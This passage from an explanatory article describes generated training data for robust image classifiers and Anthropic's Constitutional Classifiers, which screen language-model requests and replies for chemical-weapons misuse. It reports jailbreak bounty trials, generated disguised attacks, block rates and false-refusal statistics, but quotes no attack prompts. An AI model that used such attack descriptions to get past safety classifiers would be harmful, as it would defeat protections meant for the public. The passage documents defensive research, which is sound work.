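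Generated images of aircraft often showed the wrong number of engines or wheels, which is a serious fault when such details distinguish the categories. The researchers also passed real photographs through Stable Diffusion to add its typical visual flaws while keeping most of the content. Training on these images gave lower accuracy than training on the original photographs but higher accuracy than training on fully generated images, so both the visual flaws and the wrong content seem to reduce accuracy.

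These results concern clean accuracy, and Geng and colleagues leave robustness to future work. The CIFAR experiments also differ because their generators were trained only on the 50,000 photographs already available to the robust classifier, so there was no larger collection to search. The generated images reduce overfitting by giving adversarial training many more plausible images to attack, even though they add no new photographic evidence.

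The 2021 study allows a rough comparison between generated images and extra real photographs. A WRN-70-16 trained with images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large web collection, had reached 91.1% clean and 65.9% robust accuracy. With 100 million generated images instead, the same architecture reached 88.7% and 66.1%. The real photographs were better for clean accuracy and about equal for robustness. This is weak evidence about which source is better, because the models came from different studies and the amounts of added data were not matched. The photographs are also no longer a good option, since the collection's owners withdrew it over offensive images.

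The objection is stronger for TinyImageNet, which is a subset of ImageNet. When Wang and colleagues trained their generator only on TinyImageNet, its images raised robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4% and clean accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Images from a generator trained on all of ImageNet raised them to 31.3% and 65.2%. Most of the improvement seems to come from the additional photographs used to train the second generator. A robust classifier trained directly on those photographs might do as well or better, but the researchers did not report that comparison.

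## Generated requests for training misuse classifiers

A developer can guard a language model against misuse with a separate classifier that checks requests and replies and blocks the dangerous ones. Like the robust image classifiers, it has to handle inputs that people have deliberately altered, in this case to disguise harmful requests. Its robust accuracy is the share of disguised harmful requests it blocks, and its loss on clean data is the share of harmless requests it wrongly blocks.

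*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic trained to protect its Claude models. One checks the user's request, and the other checks Claude's reply as it is generated and can stop it partway through. Both were trained largely on text written by other language models.

### From written rules to training examples

The procedure starts from a *constitution*, a list of written rules that sorts content into harmful and harmless categories. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring and producing restricted chemicals. The harmless ones include explaining school chemistry and listing common medications. The researchers then build the training set in five steps:

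1. A language model writes requests for each category.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless replies to them.
3. A second model removes any refusals.
4. Translation, paraphrasing and other alterations produce further versions with the same labels.
5. The researchers add a pool of harmless requests and replies collected from contractors.

The generator is a "helpful-only" model, which hasn't had the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. It still sometimes refuses or goes off topic. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" would be label noise if it stayed in the training set as an example of a harmful reply.

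The alterations in step 4 don't change the label, since a dangerous request is still dangerous when translated into French. Sharma and colleagues checked this for their test attacks by having a helpful-only model answer both the original question and the altered one. They discarded the altered version if the two answers had too little in common.

Each classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which it blocks. To find false alarms, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals. They limited refusals on each, for example allowing a rise of at most 0.5 points on WildChat's longer conversations. They then picked the thresholds that blocked the most attacks within those limits.

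The limits on false alarms have to be strict because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% receives one million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones. It refuses 5,000 of the harmless requests. If it also refuses 95 of the harmful ones, about 98% of the requests it refuses are harmless. Even at a rate of 0.05%, the 500 wrongful refusals would outnumber the correct ones by about five to one.

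### Reducing the prototype's refusals

The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its developers put robustness first. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break it in a trial that offered rewards for success. No reported attack drew answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions one attack that worked across questions in a bounty programme. The trial tested the prototype against real people, but a system that refuses almost half of ordinary traffic will stop many attacks simply because it refuses so much.

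An improved version refused about 1.74% of real traffic. Sharma and colleagues wrote many more harmless rules, reset the thresholds, and used more training data and more kinds of alteration. They also started from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to reduce computation. Because they made these changes together, the effect of each is unknown. Raising the thresholds alone would have reduced refusals, but it would normally let more attacks through. On a sample of prompts from the trial, fewer attacks succeeded against the new version than against the prototype, which suggests that the classifiers themselves had improved. However, the participants had written those prompts against the prototype, and might have done better with access to the new version.

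The researchers tested a third version, for chemical weapons only, more thoroughly.

| Measure | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful requests blocked | 14% without classifiers, 95% with them | Generated attacks on ten questions |
| Extra refusals in ordinary use | 0.38 points | 5,000 real Claude.ai conversations |
| Extra refusals of chemistry requests | 3.4 points | 1,000 real requests from WildChat |
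| False alarms on chemistry questions in MMLU | 1.5% | Exam questions |
| False alarms on chemistry questions in GPQA | 26.1% | Harder exam questions |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | Estimate from 1,000 real exchanges |

The 95% figure comes entirely from synthetic tests. The attacks used kinds of alteration that the classifiers had not trained on, which makes the test more demanding, but people may think of kinds that the test did not include.

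The 0.38-point rise was measured on real traffic, so it doesn't depend on how well generated requests imitate real ones. It amounts to about 19 conversations, and given sampling error, the true figure could be from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. Nobody sorted these conversations into harmless and harmful, so a few of the refusals may have been correct.

Extra refusals also varied by topic. The rate for chemistry requests was 3.4%, about nine times the rate for ordinary traffic. At that rate, someone who asks 20 unrelated chemistry questions has about an even chance of at least one extra refusal. Sharma and colleagues attribute the 26.1% rate on GPQA to the classifiers' limited ability in advanced chemistry, and larger classifiers generally produced fewer false alarms on such questions. The rules describing harmless content may also contribute, because many of them cover school or household chemistry,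 so advanced questions may be unlike the harmless examples in training.

### Subject and intention

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 requests for help with chemical weapons and 1,000 harmless requests about gardening, essays and travel. A classifier that blocks everything about chemistry gets all 2,000 right. If 2% of real harmless requests concern chemistry, it wrongly blocks 20,000 of every million harmless requests. The training labels are all correct, but the harmless examples include no chemistry questions. Adding 500 harmless chemistry questions makes this rule wrong on 500 of the 2,500 examples. To fit them, the classifier has to use some other feature, such as what the user wants to do with the chemical.

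The harmless rules for the chemical-weapons version fall into three groups, each of which should discourage a different shortcut.

| Group, all labelled harmless | Examples | Shortcut it should discourage |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless chemistry | Baking, batteries, the colours of fireworks | Blocking anything about chemistry |
| Harmful requests on other subjects | Counterfeit money, phishing | Blocking anything that sounds criminal |
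| Harmless requests on other subjects | Gardening, "purification of natural gas" | Blocking words that also occur in dangerous requests |

The second group counts as harmless only because this classifier is limited to chemical weapons. The third group includes phrases that use words from the harmful rules in an innocent sense, such as "Increasing concentration when working".

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers without these generated harmless examples, keeping only the fixed pool of harmless text, and found that including the examples improved robustness by over 40%. Harmless examples can help a classifier catch harmful requests because they can let the developer lower the score at which it refuses a request. If harmless chemistry questions score as high as 0.9, the developer has to set the threshold above 0.9 to avoid refusing them, and a harmful request that scores 0.8 gets through.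 If better training lowers the harmless questions' scores to 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 blocks the harmful request without refusing those questions.

Leaving out any one of the three groups also reduced performance, especially for the classifier that reads replies. No single group mattered most for both classifiers. In preliminary experiments, the researchers reduced false alarms by finding topics that one version refused too often, adding them to the harmless rules, and retraining.

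A classifier can also confuse a request's subject with its intention because the model it was built from already did. Classifiers built from a safety-trained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse than those built from the version without safety training. Sharma and colleagues suggest that safety training gives the model a broader idea of harm, such as treating every discussion of explosives as dangerous, which conflicts with the narrower rules the classifier is meant to apply.

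*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier whose rules cover both harmful behaviour and legitimate contexts, such as journalism, victim support and legal discussion. Its developers use the rules to generate harmless requests that share the topic and vocabulary of harmful ones but have a different purpose.

### More examples and noisier examples

Sharma and colleagues also changed the amount and variety of the generated data. Classifiers trained on more of the data blocked substantially more attacks at the same limit on false alarms. Adding more kinds of alteration also generally helped in an experiment that used a quarter of the training text.

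The researchers had a language model write new attacks, but many drew replies that didn't answer the harmful question the attack was meant to ask. Training on these attacks made the classifiers perform worse. Keeping only attacks whose replies a model had judged harmful wasn't enough, because using all of them made the classifiers refuse too many harmless requests. The researchers therefore kept only attacks whose replies overlapped enough with a reference answer. To balance them, they added a nearly equal number of harmless questions on the same topics, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, the two sets usually made up less than 2% of the training examples.

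For the chemical-weapons version, they left both sets out because preliminary experiments had shown that some of the supposedly harmless questions were too similar to the harmful categories and made the data noisier. Khan and Misri found something similar in their experiment with support tickets, where wrong labels did more damage when they named the option most easily confused with the correct one.

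This complicates the approach in *HaloGuard 1.0*. Harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones can help a classifier distinguish the two, but they are also the hardest to label correctly. A developer who generates them needs labeling rules precise enough to decide the difficult cases.

### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the computation needed by screening exchanges in two stages. The first stage is a *linear probe*, which calculates a score as a weighted sum of numbers from inside the protected model. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier that reads the request and reply together, and the system blocks an exchange if a weighted average of the two scores is too high. A false alarm from the probe therefore adds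 some computation but need not cause a refusal.

Over a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. Anthropic says the system adds roughly 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

Anthropic also describes the change in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two figures are not directly comparable because they come from different protected models, rules and thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier design and compared it with three newer ones. In their table, they count a human tester's attack as a serious failure if it got more than five of eight harmful questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

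| Design | Computing cost, earlier design = 100 | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and reply | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final design refused about a third fewer requests than the rebuilt design, but slightly more than the two intermediate designs, so its clearest advantage over those two is its lower cost. Its lower failure rate is based on one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the rebuilt design. If the two designs were equally robust, a difference at least this favourable to the final design would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

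Training the probe raised a labelling problem of its own. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless question, and only one of them later turns harmful. Each label covers a whole conversation, so the same opening counts as harmful in one example and harmless in the other. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm throughout the opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position t in a conversation by

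w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s),

where z_t is the probe's score at that position, averaged over the last 16 tokens (words or parts of words), and the sum runs over all positions s. If a harmful conversation has one position with a score of −3 and another with a score of 3, the first gets only about 0.25% of the weight. The probe can therefore rate a harmless opening as harmless at almost no penalty. In a harmless conversation with nine positions at −3 and one at 3, the single false alarm gets about 98% of the weight, so training concentrates on correcting it.

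The probe needed about a quarter of the generated training set, and more examples did not improve it. Sharma and colleagues had found that more data helped their classifiers, which were full language models. The probe may have stopped improving sooner because it is a weighted sum, which can represent far fewer distinctions than a language model. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the larger classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues suggest training on data that better represent real traffic and generating examples near the boundary between allowed and disallowed content.

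A developer's caution also affects how often a system interrupts harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards were deliberately conservative at launch and triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That figure counts sessions and covers several subjects, so it can't be compared with 0.05% of requests. Flagged requests go to a less capable model, so a false alarm may give the user a weaker answer instead of none.

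Two months later, an update cut these switches for biology requests by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026). Users should notice the difference mainly in everyday health and educational questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that work with both beneficial and dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology, remains blocked. Anthropic also chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity in the later Fable 5.1, whose classifiers still block some benign uses. Better harmless examples alone won't remove such refusals, because Anthropic has decided to accept them.
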